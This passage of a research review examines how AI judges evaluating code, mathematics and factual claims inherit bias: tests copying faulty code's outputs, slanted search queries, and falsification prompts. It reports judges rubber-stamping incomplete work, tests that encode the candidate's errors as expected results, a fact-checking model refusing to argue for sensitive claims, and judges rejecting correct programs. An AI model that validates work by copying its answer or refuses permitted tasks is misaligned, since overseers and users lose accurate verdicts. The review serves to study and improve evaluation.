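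Under-investigation carries over more easily to judges without the cue. The judge that stopped at the 12-row table needed only an expectation that the work was complete, and a tidy set of output tables could have created that expectation without any expert. Rereading a borderline fact also carries over more easily. In a task about musical instruments in a museum, an agent called one a huqin, while the museum's catalog lists it as an erhu, a member of the huqin family. Without the cue, the judge accepted this as close enough in two of three runs. With the cue, it looked up the same catalog entry and encyclopedia article but failed the answer as factually incorrect in all three. A judge that already leans toward "incorrect" for its own reasons could interpret a borderline fact the same way.

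## Do tests and calculations written after reading an answer repeat its errors?

To test a program, a judge needs an input and the output that a correct program would give for it. The judge can work out that output from the task description, but it has usually just read the candidate program, whose code already contains one answer. If the judge takes its expected output from that code, the candidate will pass the test whether or not it is right.

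Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models write tests after seeing faulty code but never state whether they think the code is right. When a model's test repeats an error, these experiments therefore can't show whether the model believes the code is correct or habitually describes whatever the code does.

### One input, two expected outputs

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. Its function StringUtils.equals should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored as different types of object, such as a String and a StringBuilder. A faulty version uses String's own equality method, which returns true only if the other object is also a String. It therefore returns false when comparing the String "abc" with a StringBuilder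 that contains "abc".

A model that had read the faulty version wrote a test with this pair as the input and "false" as the expected output. The table shows that test alongside three others. The first and last rows are invented.

| Inputs | Expected output | On the faulty version | On the corrected version | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "abc" and "abc" | true | passes | passes | Valid, but can't expose this fault |
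| "abc" and a StringBuilder containing "abc" | false | passes | fails | Misguided |
| "abc" and a StringBuilder containing "abc" | true | fails | passes | Effective |
| "abc" and "ABC" | true | fails | fails | Wrong about both versions |

The misguided test and the effective test use the same input, which exposes the fault. In the misguided test, the model recorded the faulty answer as the correct one.

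Zhao and colleagues can tell these four kinds apart because they have both versions of the function. A judge has only the candidate, so it sees the same result for the first two rows, where both tests pass, and for the last two, where both fail. A judge with tools can also produce a misguided test more directly, by running the candidate and recording its output as the expected output.

### Faulty code against corrected code

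Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens on 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects that includes the code before and after each fix. They used eleven models, all now old, and ran two of them with and without extended reasoning. Each model read a faulty or corrected method with some of the surrounding code and wrote unit tests for it. The researchers then ran every test on both versions.

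A larger share of the models' tests were misguided when the models had read the faulty code than when they had read the corrected code (3.84% versus 0.46%), and a smaller share were effective (2.98% versus 8.51%).

These percentages look small because most tests can't tell the faulty code from the corrected code. Among the tests that can, the contrast is much larger. After reading faulty code, a setup wrote on average 138 misguided and 104 effective tests, so 57% of these tests had the faulty output as the expected one. After reading corrected code, it wrote 16 and 304, so the share was 5%. The total number of tests that could tell the versions apart was 321 after reading corrected code and 242 after reading faulty code, a much smaller difference. Reading the faulty code therefore harmed the expected outputs much more than the inputs.

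The comparison with corrected code exaggerates the harm, though, because the corrected code contains the right answer, which a judge never has. Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the surrounding code alone, without the method itself. In that condition, 1.62% of tests were misguided and 2.52% were effective. Compared with this, seeing the faulty method more than doubled the share of misguided tests but also slightly raised the share of effective ones. Some tests were misguided even when the model had not seen the fault, presumably because the fault was a natural mistake to make or because the surrounding code contained hints of it.

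Models with extended reasoning did worse. On average, 4.61% of the tests they wrote from faulty code were misguided, against 2.94% for the other models, although they wrote more effective tests when given the corrected code. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, the two models that ran in both modes, each wrote a larger share of misguided tests with reasoning than without. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models which understand code better are more easily misled by it, which is plausible because a model has to trace faulty code accurately to predict its wrong output. Among tests that bore on the fault, 64% of those from reasoning models had the faulty output as the expected result, against 46% for the other models, so the difference was not only due to reasoning models reaching the fault more often.

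The researchers also measured how probable the finished tests were under other models. Under DeepSeek-V3, each token (a word or piece of a word) of a misguided test was on average about 10% more probable after the faulty code than after the corrected code, while each token of an effective test was about 7% less probable. Two other models showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that seeing code makes its behavior seem like the expected behavior, though it doesn't show whether a model believes the code is right.

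The wording of the request may account for part of the effect. The prompt addressed the model as a professional Java developer and asked for unit tests, which developers often write to record what working code does, so that they notice if a later change breaks it. A model that assumes the code is correct may therefore be reading the request in an ordinary way. A judge asked whether a program is correct has more reason to be suspicious.

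### Why the earlier count was too high

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already tried to measure how far faulty code misleads models. They used eleven models from 2024 or earlier and short Python exercises. Of the tests written from faulty code, 34.8% passed on the faulty program, compared with 26.3% of the tests written from correct code.

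Zhao and colleagues object that a faulty program usually behaves correctly on most inputs, so a valid test can pass on it. The older count would treat any test that passes on the faulty program as evidence that the model had been misled, even one that compares "abc" with "abc". In Zhao and colleagues' data, 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the corrected one.

The older study supports the same point. When models had seen only correct code and so had no fault to copy, 26.3% of their tests still passed on the faulty program. The remaining gap of 8.5 points may well reflect misguided tests, but it could also reflect other differences between the two sets. The 94% comes from Java library methods, so the older count may have been off by less on Huang and colleagues' short exercises.

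Two other results from that study are more useful for judges. Adding faulty code to a task description lowered the share of valid tests from about 72% to 47%. When GPT-4 had a task description, at least 97% of its invalid tests had the wrong expected output. With faulty code and no description, nearly half of the invalid tests had unsuitable inputs instead.

### Tests written from the task description

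Zhao and colleagues' models did not have the task description, which a judge normally sees along with the candidate. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used three sets of Python exercises that include descriptions. They had five models write ten solutions to each exercise and kept only those that gave wrong outputs but passed at least half of the reference tests. From these, they kept the solution that was hardest to catch for each exercise. The models then wrote tests for these programs in fresh sessions, from the description alone, the code alone, or both.

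Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Konstantinou and colleagues also report that adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2% on average, without stating whether they mean percentage points. They must mean percentage points, because a relative fall of 13% from 25% would leave about 22%, not 14%. The numbers are still slightly inconsistent. Subtracting 13.2 points from 25% gives about 12%, and for one comparison the paper reports an average gap of 11.7, though the five figures it gives average 12.7. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the result, which was the same for all five models and statistically significant for each.

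Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. This is a concern for judges, because having the correct specification in the prompt didn't make the models use it for their expected outputs. On one set of exercises, tests written only from deliberately weakened descriptions (such as ones with vague wording) still beat tests written from the full description and the code by 11 to 14 points.

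The researchers also simulated an ordinary coding session by leaving the model's faulty solution in the conversation and asking for tests in the next message. For all five models, these tests again detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone in a fresh session, by 8 to 18 points.

Asking the models to think harder did not close the gap. Konstantinou and colleagues had them summarize the code first, reason step by step about what to test, or answer verification questions about a draft of the tests. When the models could see the code, each method left fault detection 13 to 16 points below what they achieved from the description alone. Step-by-step reasoning produced 28% more tests than the description alone, and verification questions produced 61% more. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with verification questions and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller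 set detected more faults, so counting tests would have misled a developer about which set was better.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, does not explain the difference either, since it exceeded 95% almost everywhere. The researchers also counted how often a test's input made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, regardless of the test's expected output. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest such differences, yet detected the most faults. Konstantinou and colleagues think the likely explanation is that models that had seen the code wrote tests that reached the faults but accepted the faulty results. They did not examine the expected outputs directly, but their explanation matches what Zhao and colleagues found by running each test on both versions.

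These figures also show that passing every test written by such models is only weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose a judge gives a program a 0.70 probability of being correct, and the program passes all its tests. If the tests would have caught 25% of wrong programs, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the probability rises to 0.76. If they would have caught 14%, the ratio is 1.16 and the probability rises to 0.73. This calculation assumes that correct programs always pass, and it understates the value of testing in general because the researchers deliberately left out the easy faults.

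This setup resembles judging in that the model sees the task and the candidate and picks its own tests, but here the models were testing code they had written. Huang and colleagues found that, for the older models they studied, swapping correct code for faulty code lowered the share of valid tests by 8.5 percentage points when the code was the model's own and by 17.1 when it was not. If that still holds, a judge could be misled more than Konstantinou and colleagues' models were, since its candidate usually comes from somewhere else. But the results varied widely between models and changed sign for some, so the comparison is a weak guide to current models.

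### Replacing the code with a description

When no good task description exists, a model can write one from the code. Zhao and colleagues had each model describe what the method was meant to do, warning it not to quote the code because the code might be faulty. The model then wrote tests from the description and the surrounding code, but not the method itself.

They compared this with several variations. In one, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing safeguards in the code, then described a version without these problems. In another, it looked for the same problems but skipped the description and wrote its tests with the code still in view.

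| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Faulty methods caught, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Neither the code nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Description and faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Description written after a search for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |
| Faulty code, with a search for faults first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 54 |

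Removing the code mattered at least as much as adding the description. When the models saw both, they wrote nearly as many misguided tests as when they saw only the code, which fits Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that a summary of the code didn't help. Telling the models to search for faults with the code still visible barely changed either percentage. They caught faults in nine more methods, but they also wrote more tests.

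With the code removed and no description in its place, the models had too little information. Only 57% of their tests passed on either version, compared with 81% of tests written from the description. Withholding the candidate is therefore useful only if the judge has another source for the right answer, such as a clear task description.

A description written from faulty code can repeat the fault. One method in the study builds the HTML for a tooltip, and the faulty version doesn't escape special characters in the text. In the plain description, the text "should be properly escaped", but by the caller. The model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones from it. In the description written after a search for faults, escaping was part of the method's job, and the model wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

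Two people checked all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus had written after a search for faults. Gemini's descriptions still contained the original fault in 15% of cases and described the correct behavior in 62%. For Qwen's, the figures were 21% and 47%. When its description still contained the fault, Gemini wrote at least one misguided test for half of the methods. Even when its description was right, it caught only 80 of 198 faults, so a correct specification doesn't ensure that a model will test the input that exposes the fault.

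Descriptions also helped when the models could revise their work. Over three rounds, Zhao and colleagues returned error messages for tests that would not run and asked the models to correct them. The corrections added an average of 32 misguided and 18 effective tests when the models saw the faulty code, and 18 misguided and 36 effective tests when they had the description. A judge that repairs its own tests while looking at the candidate answer may produce more working tests that repeat the answer's mistakes.

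A judge doesn't know in advance whether the candidate is faulty, so a remedy must not make its tests of correct programs worse. On corrected code, tests written from descriptions failed slightly more often than tests written from the code (39% versus 37%) and covered slightly more lines.

### When a test fails

A failed test can also mislead, because its expected output may be wrong. Among the tests that Zhao and colleagues' models wrote from faulty code, about 16% ran but failed on both the faulty and corrected programs, and only 3% were effective, failing on the faulty program and passing on the corrected one. So when one of these tests ran and failed on the faulty program, there was only about a 15% chance that the corrected program would pass it. Using descriptions raised that to about 22%.

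A failed test is strong evidence against a program only if the expected output is right, and with these models it was usually wrong. A judge that leans toward "correct" can therefore justify dismissing a failure as the test's error, and most of the time it will be right. The judge in the date example did the same when it excused the output for 05/06/2023, but that test was valid. Before attributing a failure to either the test or the program, a judge should work out the expected output again from the task description, without using the candidate's output.

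### Judging code through self-written tests

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studies how irrelevant features of code sway judges. A small part of the study asked for a verdict, which none of the other test-writing experiments did. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and the candidates were Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them correct. The judge first wrote at least three tests from the problem description, without seeing the solution. It then read the solution and the tests and reasoned about what the program would output, without running it.

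This method lowered the judge's average accuracy from 71.6% to 66.75%. The judge became more likely to reject programs, whether they were correct or wrong. Its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 69.7% on wrong programs but fell from 79.7% to 63.8% on correct ones.

Since the judge wrote its tests before it saw the program, it can't have copied the program's faults into them. Invalid tests could explain the extra rejections. If about 16% of tests had outputs that no version of the program would give, as in Zhao and colleagues' data, about 41% of sets of three independent tests would contain at least one invalid test. The tasks and models differ, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible. The judge may also have made mistakes when it traced the programs without running them.

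Moon and colleagues then added irrelevant features to the programs, such as a comment reading "correct code", a comment that described the task wrongly, or random variable names. They describe the protection from tests as modest. Tests reduced the average change in accuracy that these features caused from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The "correct code" comment raised approval of correct programs by about 8 points with or without tests. It lowered detection of wrong programs by 6.7 points with tests and 11.7 without them.

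The tests were the same kind with or without the comment, so the remaining bias must have entered when the judge read the program and worked out its results. Running the tests would keep bias from entering this way, since a comment can't change what a program outputs. The experiment therefore has little bearing on a judge that runs its tests, except as a warning that tests written from the description aren't necessarily valid.

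### Calculations that copy the candidate's method

Judges often check mathematical answers by writing a short program, but the program can repeat the answer's error. Suppose a question asks for the probability of rolling at least one six in four rolls of a die, and the candidate multiplies 4 by 1/6 and answers 0.667. If the judge writes a program that computes 4 × 1/6, the program prints 0.667, and the judge reports that running code has confirmed the answer.

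The arithmetic is correct, but the method is wrong because it counts outcomes with two or more sixes more than once. The correct probability of at least one six in four rolls is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.518. A program that simulated 100,000 sets of four rolls would print a figure close to that, and the judge would see that it disagreed with the answer.

Repeating the candidate's formula catches only arithmetic slips. As an invented example, suppose such slips account for 10% of wrong answers and wrong methods for the rest. The copied calculation then agrees with 90% of wrong answers. If it also agrees with 99% of right ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises a belief of 0.70 that the answer is right to only 0.72. If slips accounted for half of wrong answers, the ratio would be about 2 and the belief would rise to 0.82. A separate calculation that agreed with 95% of right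 answers and 10% of wrong ones would have a ratio of 9.5 and raise the belief to 0.96. The value of rerunning a formula therefore depends on the kind of mistake the candidate is likely to have made.

No study covered here measures how often judges copy a candidate's method into their own calculations. Findeis and colleagues gave their judge a math checker, but comparing the judge's accuracy with and without tools can't show whether a calculation started from the question or from the candidate's formula. If the math checker returned only its conclusion, as their code runner did, the judge could not have noticed when the code repeated the candidate's method.

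Indirect evidence suggests that judges copy errors from answers they have read. The models Konstantinou and colleagues tested largely ignored a correct task description once they had seen code, and *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models tend to accept the stated answer of a finished chain of reasoning without reworking it. A model can often solve a mathematics problem itself, though, and compare its answer with the candidate's. Working from the question reduces copying but doesn't make the judge fully independent, because different attempts by one model can share a mistake, as repeated tests can.

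Some checks don't use the candidate's method. If the candidate claims that 1 and 6 solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the judge can put each number into the equation. The results are 2 and 12 instead of 0, so both are wrong. The judge doesn't have to solve the equation or assess the candidate's working, but this check can't reveal a solution that the candidate left out.

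## Do search queries lean toward the expected answer?

A judge that searches the web supplies only a query, not the expected output it would have to supply for a test, and the pages it gets back come from people who have never seen the candidate. But the wording of the query affects which pages come back, so a judge that expects a claim to be true may end up reading mostly pages that agree with it.

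No study covered here measures whether a judge that formed its own verdict writes search queries that lean toward it. The evidence comes from people who already held beliefs when they searched, from a fact-checking system in which researchers told a model which side to take, and from the instructions that current fact-checking judges follow.

### How wording selects pages

Search engines rank a page higher when it resembles the query. Keyword engines compare the words in each, and rare words count for more than common ones. Many engines now also compare meanings, by turning the query and each page into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are about similar things. Stafford's *Confirmation bias in search* gives the example of searching for "health benefits of coriander", which favors pages that contain the phrase "health benefits".

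Suppose a judge is checking the false claim that the Great Wall of China can be seen from the Moon, and the search engine holds two pages. Page A reads "The Great Wall is so long that it is visible from the Moon". Page B reads "Astronauts call the story of the Great Wall and the Moon a myth". The table shows how many words each page shares with each of three possible queries, leaving out common words such as "the" and "from".

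| Query | Type | Shared with page A | Shared with page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon | Presupposes the claim | 4 | 3 |
| Great Wall Moon | Neutral | 3 | 3 |
| Great Wall Moon myth astronauts | Looks for a denial | 3 | 5 |

A third page that reads "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" would match the presupposing query as well as page A does, because keyword search gives little weight to a word as common as "not". Wording therefore biases a keyword search mainly when people who reject a claim use different words from people who repeat it.

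A page that agrees with a presupposing query is weak evidence, because pages also repeat popular false claims. In an invented example, such a query finds a supporting page for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, which raises a belief of 0.70 that the claim is true to 0.73. If a neutral query ranks a supporting page first for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, that result has a ratio of 3 and raises the belief to 0.875. The presupposing query is more useful when it finds no supporting page, because the ratio is then 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and the belief falls to 0.37.

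Real search engines may correct for some of this, especially on a myth as famous as the one about the Great Wall. Stafford asked Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city and read that it was the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, where it is the only major city. When he asked whether it was a safe city, he read that it was among the safest major cities in the UK. After he posted this online, readers who tried the same searches said they saw no such difference. Stafford says he had stopped after one example because it matched his expectation. He later found differences on a few other topics with another search engine, but a handful of searches can't show how common they are.

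### People who search for what they already believe

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with almost 10,000 people. They first asked participants what they believed about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and then what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search term, for example from "more related to health risks" to "more related to health benefits". Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in either direction. The direction of people's search terms correlated with their beliefs on every topic, but only weakly (0.13 to 0.24).

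The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they chose a term to confirm their belief, and excluding those people barely changed the result. This matches Nickerson's point that people search one-sidedly without meaning to.

Leung and Urminsky then assigned the search terms at random, so that the groups would start with similar beliefs. People who googled "nuclear energy is good" had much more favorable views afterward than people who googled "nuclear energy is bad". The gap was 1.39 standard deviations, the largest of the six topics. The smallest was 0.29, for crime rates. In a follow-up, they told people that they were seeing results for different caffeine searches but showed everyone the same page. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the search results had changed people's minds, rather than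 the wording of the search.

Answers from ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5, now a very old model) also moved people's beliefs in the direction of the question, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. AI-powered Bing sometimes rewrote a one-sided query before searching, for example turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did this inconsistently, and one-sided queries about caffeine still moved people's beliefs.

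Query wording explained only part of why people kept their beliefs. In one study, half of the participants searched with their own term for caffeine and the other half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 for the balanced term. Only about 0.045 of the 0.64 came from people with different beliefs choosing terms that leaned in different directions. People mostly kept their views for other reasons, some of which may have been good.

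Two attempts to change how people searched had limited success. Asking people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, though this study had only 130 participants. In another study, people considered how the opposite term might have changed their view before they searched. This reduced the gap on the belief scale between those assigned "benefits" and those assigned "risks" from 1.67 points to 0.87.

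Leung and Urminsky report that changing the search results worked better. They built a search engine that alternated Google's results for the participant's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The average belief about caffeine moved from 4.22 to 4.72, and people found the mixed results just as useful and relevant. A chatbot that gave balanced answers about aging and mental ability shifted beliefs similarly.

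The studies don't directly compare the two kinds of remedy. One study prompted people to consider the opposite term and measured the gap between two groups with opposite search terms, while the search-engine studies measured how far the average belief moved. None measured whether people ended up closer to the truth, which is what matters for a judge. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results can expose some users to more misinformation, such as false stories about Barack Obama's birthplace. A judge that searches for denials of a true claim will often find some, so it also has to weigh the sources.

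The wording of a judge's query should affect its results too, because a search engine responds to the words regardless of who typed them. The finding that beliefs shape queries comes from studies of people, and a model's queries might lean more or less than theirs. A judge's search tool could easily copy the remedy by running a neutral query alongside each of the judge's own and mixing the results. This would not depend on the judge detecting its own bias, but someone would have to write the neutral queries, which Leung and Urminsky did by hand for topics they knew in advance.

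### A model told which side to search for

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how a slanted query affects HerO, an automatic fact-checker that placed second in a 2024 fact-checking competition. A language model first writes several short fact-checking articles about the claim without looking anything up, and HerO searches for documents that resemble the claim and these articles. It narrows the results by comparing meanings, writes questions that the evidence answers, and gives the questions and answers to a model that labels the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Bakke and Heggelund used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, now an old and small model, for every step.

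The system ran on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. It searched a fixed store of documents instead of the live web. In separate runs, the model was instructed to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it, or gave a balanced view. The later steps stayed the same. One claim was that the actor Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting article cited a biography of Jobs, while the refuting article called the story a popular myth.

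The system retrieved different documents depending on the article's stance. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of documents that both retrieved by the number that either retrieved. The overlap was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting runs, 0.56 for the refuting and balanced runs, and between those values for the supporting and balanced runs. They conclude that about half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each stance.

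That overstates the difference somewhat. If two runs each retrieve 100 documents and share 59, they retrieve 141 distinct documents in total, and 59/141 is 0.42. So about 41% of the documents in the supporting run were missing from the refuting run, assuming both were the same size. For the refuting and balanced runs, the figure is about 28%. The share that appeared in only one of the three runs must be equal or lower.

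The model refused at least once to write in support of 94 of the 500 claims, compared with 2 claims when it had to refute them. According to the abstract, the model refused when it believed the claim was false, but the body of the paper attributes the refusals to harmful or sensitive topics. The examples fit both explanations. One is "5G causes COVID-19", which is both false and sensitive. Bakke and Heggelund did not compare the refusals with the model's own opinion of each claim, so the cause remains open. The refusals affected only 214 (5.3%) of the supporting articles. A claim with any refusals lost a little over two of its eight supporting articles on average.

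A judge whose search model behaves like this would gather evidence against sensitive claims more readily than evidence for them, even when the claims are true. Its queries would look the same as those of a judge that had decided the claim was false, although no one had given it a verdict in advance.

### Stable verdicts from different evidence

The overall share of each verdict changed little. With its usual instructions, the system labeled 28.4% of claims as supported and 66.8% as refuted. With supporting articles, the figures were 32.4% and 62.8%. With refuting or balanced articles, no label's share moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict step is remarkably robust to differences in the evidence.

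The totals can't show how many individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A rise of 4 points, or 20 claims, could mean that 20 claims moved from refuted to supported, or that 60 moved that way and 40 moved the other way. Accuracy also fell a little with slanted articles. The competition's score, which credits a correct verdict only if the evidence is good enough, was 0.518 with the usual instructions, 0.480 with supporting articles, 0.490 with refuting ones and 0.522 with balanced ones. The drop from 0.518 to 0.480 equals about 19 claims.

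Bakke and Heggelund trace one false claim, about a US politician and a fraud settlement, through all the runs. The balanced and refuting runs correctly labeled it refuted, the supporting run found conflicting evidence, and the run with the usual instructions found "not enough evidence". Yet the supporting, balanced and usual-instructions runs had the same first three pieces of evidence. Their verdicts must have differed because of evidence lower in the list, or because of random variation in how the models wrote questions and reached verdicts. The effect of stance is hard to separate from such variation without repeated runs of the same setup.

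The example also suggests why the totals were stable. If the most relevant documents rank near the top whatever the query's stance, the verdict model gets much the same evidence each time, and the differences are further down the ranking. The documents may also have contained similar information in different words, a possibility Bakke and Heggelund mention. Or the verdict model may have leaned so heavily toward "refuted" on this collection that only a large change in the evidence would have changed its verdicts.

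The model did make some use of the retrieved evidence. In a separate experiment, Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama for verdicts without retrieval, and it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims, against 2.4% for the full system. The two sets of verdicts matched on only 31% of claims.

These results apply more to a broad search than to a judge that chooses its own queries. HerO kept the top 5,000 documents at its first step and then narrowed them down, so a slanted article could still retrieve the decisive document. It also could not stop early. Xiao and Yu's search agents had only eight tool calls, and a user's wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of some of them. The number of documents each system examined may explain the difference in results, though the models, tasks and sources of bias also differed.

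HerO also separates searching from reaching a verdict, which many judges do not. Its verdict model received questions and answers and had no instruction to take a side. When a judge runs its own searches, the same model chooses the queries and reads the results, so if it chose a one-sided query, it may read the results in the same one-sided way.

### How fact-checking judges write queries

Some current systems give the query writer no instruction about stance. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a judge called VERIFY, which breaks a model's answer into separate statements and checks each one on Google. For each statement, Llama 3 70B writes a query, reads the results and writes a better query, for five rounds. The prompt calls for queries that "verify the STATEMENT's factual accuracy", seek new information and balance specificity with breadth, but it never tells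 the model to look for evidence against the statement.

The query writer sees the full statement, so its wording can easily end up in the query. One of the paper's examples of a checkable statement is "RTX 3060 has a memory bandwidth of 360 Gbps". Another example in the paper gives this graphics card's bandwidth as 360 GB/s, which is eight times as much because a byte is eight bits. A query such as "RTX 3060 memory bandwidth 360" would favor pages that contain the number 360, and a judge could easily overlook the unit. The query "RTX 3060 memory bandwidth" omits the figure, so the judge has to find it on the page and compare.

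VERIFY's final prompt is more balanced than its search prompt, since it tells the model to consider whether the results support the statement, contradict it or leave it undecided. But the model can weigh only the results its queries returned. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that VERIFY's verdicts correlated better with human judgments than those of the other methods they tested. This shows that the whole system works comparatively well, but it doesn't show whether the queries lean toward the expected answer.

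Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025), in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, had a model write several queries per statement from different angles, partly to reduce bias in the search results. With GPT-4o-mini, using three queries instead of one raised the F1 score from 0.462 to 0.770 on scientific claims and from 0.472 to 0.600 on claims that require combining two facts. With five queries, the score on the two-fact claims fell back to 0.538. Each collection had only 100 claims, so some of these differences are probably noise. Trinh and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their stance, and extra queries can help just by finding more pages. They also told the model to use keywords from the claim, which could make all the queries lean the same way.

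SkillCheck is the clearest attempt to build a search for opposing evidence into a judge. Chen, He and Li describe it in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026). They turned the public guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checking team into ten short instruction files for a language model. The file on confirmation bias requires a search for counter-evidence, sets standards of impartiality and adds a self-check before the verdict.

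SkillCheck was 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the same system without the files on 491 AVeriTeC claims, depending on the model. The smallest gain, for Qwen3.5-35B, was not statistically significant. On 199 claims that the system checked on the open web, the gains were 5.6 to 7.0 points. Most of the benefit came from the search stage. With GPT-4o, using the files only for search raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and using them for the verdict as well added another 1.0 point.

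Chen and colleagues did not test the confirmation-bias file on its own. In their comparisons, they removed all the files, replaced them with AFP's original guidelines, split them by stage, or restricted them to the search stage. The gain at the search stage could therefore come from the counter-evidence search, the advice on wording queries, the advice on judging sources, or a combination.

The model can also skip the required search for counter-evidence. At every step, it sees a list of files and opens those it considers relevant, which may be none. The requirement is in one of these files, so it takes effect only if the model opens that file. A model that is already confident in its verdict might not open it, though Chen and colleagues don't test this.

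Their example searches suggest that much of the effect came from other advice. One claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary, not mandatory, in the US. Without the files, the system searched for "US President Trump vaccines voluntary mandatory September 2020" and found the evidence conflicting. With them, it also searched for a statement and an executive order, found that vaccine mandates are mostly a matter for states and local governments, and correctly rejected the claim. The added queries targeted official sources, but none was worded to find a denial.

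For the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in cities, the system left the number out of its queries both with and without the files, so the queries were neutral in the sense used above. The files led to more searches for official statistics, but the system found no direct source for the year in question and answered "not enough evidence". Without the files, it had accepted estimates of 53% to 54% as close enough and reached the correct verdict, so stricter searching can turn a correct verdict into an undecided one.

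### What studies of search agents have measured

Jhaveri and colleagues point out that research on confirmation bias in language models has mostly examined how models judge a claim they are given. Their games measure which evidence a model seeks, but with number triples rather than search queries, so the results can't show how a belief affects a query's wording.

Xiao and Yu's study is still the closest measurement with real queries. It recorded each agent's queries, the documents it retrieved and opened, and its answer. The hypotheses were a user's suggestion or an agent's own guess about invented people and books, not a verdict on a piece of work. Yen and colleagues planted no belief and counted queries that pursued a wrong candidate, but they did not record the system's belief before its first search.

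None of these studies isolates the effect of a judge's own provisional verdict on its queries. Bakke and Heggelund unintentionally came close. They had Llama's verdicts on 500 claims before any search, and the articles it wrote for the search without being told to take a side, but they did not check whether the articles leaned toward the verdicts. These balanced articles shared more retrieved documents with the refuting articles than with the supporting ones. However, the system judged most of the claims false, so an unbiased writer could have produced the same pattern.

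## Does asking the judge to refute its verdict help?

A falsification prompt is an instruction to a judge to look for evidence that its current belief is wrong. The judge may have to give reasons why the opposite might be true, find a concrete counterexample (such as an input on which a program fails), or make a series of attempts at refutation with a rule for when to stop. Reasons alone prove little because a judge can nearly always think of one, but a valid input on which a program fails shows that the program is incorrect.

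### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that people's judgments are biased because they don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how people test an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did.

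Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar effect on anchoring among experts in a real-world setting. Listing arguments against a suggested number reduced its influence. They think an anchor mostly brings to mind knowledge that agrees with it, so people have to deliberately recall knowledge that contradicts it.

Similar instructions have had mixed results with language models. Think-in-Opposites helped the rule-discovery players that could reason first, while Xiao and Yu's instruction to search for contrary evidence helped two search agents and hurt a third. Neither study asked a model to find fault with finished work, a task in which a judge may invent faults.

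### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often judges reject correct programs. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired each with a correct and a faulty program. Five models, all now old, decided without running each program whether it met its task description. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was "no".

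The table gives the results on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs the judge rejected and the second is the share of faulty programs it accepted.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26%, 2% | 59%, 0% | 73%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%, 2% | 34%, 1% | 36%, 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26%, 9% | 23%, 7% | 34%, 5% |
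| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 17% | 87%, 7% | 84%, 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36%, 7% | 31%, 15% | 49%, 5% |

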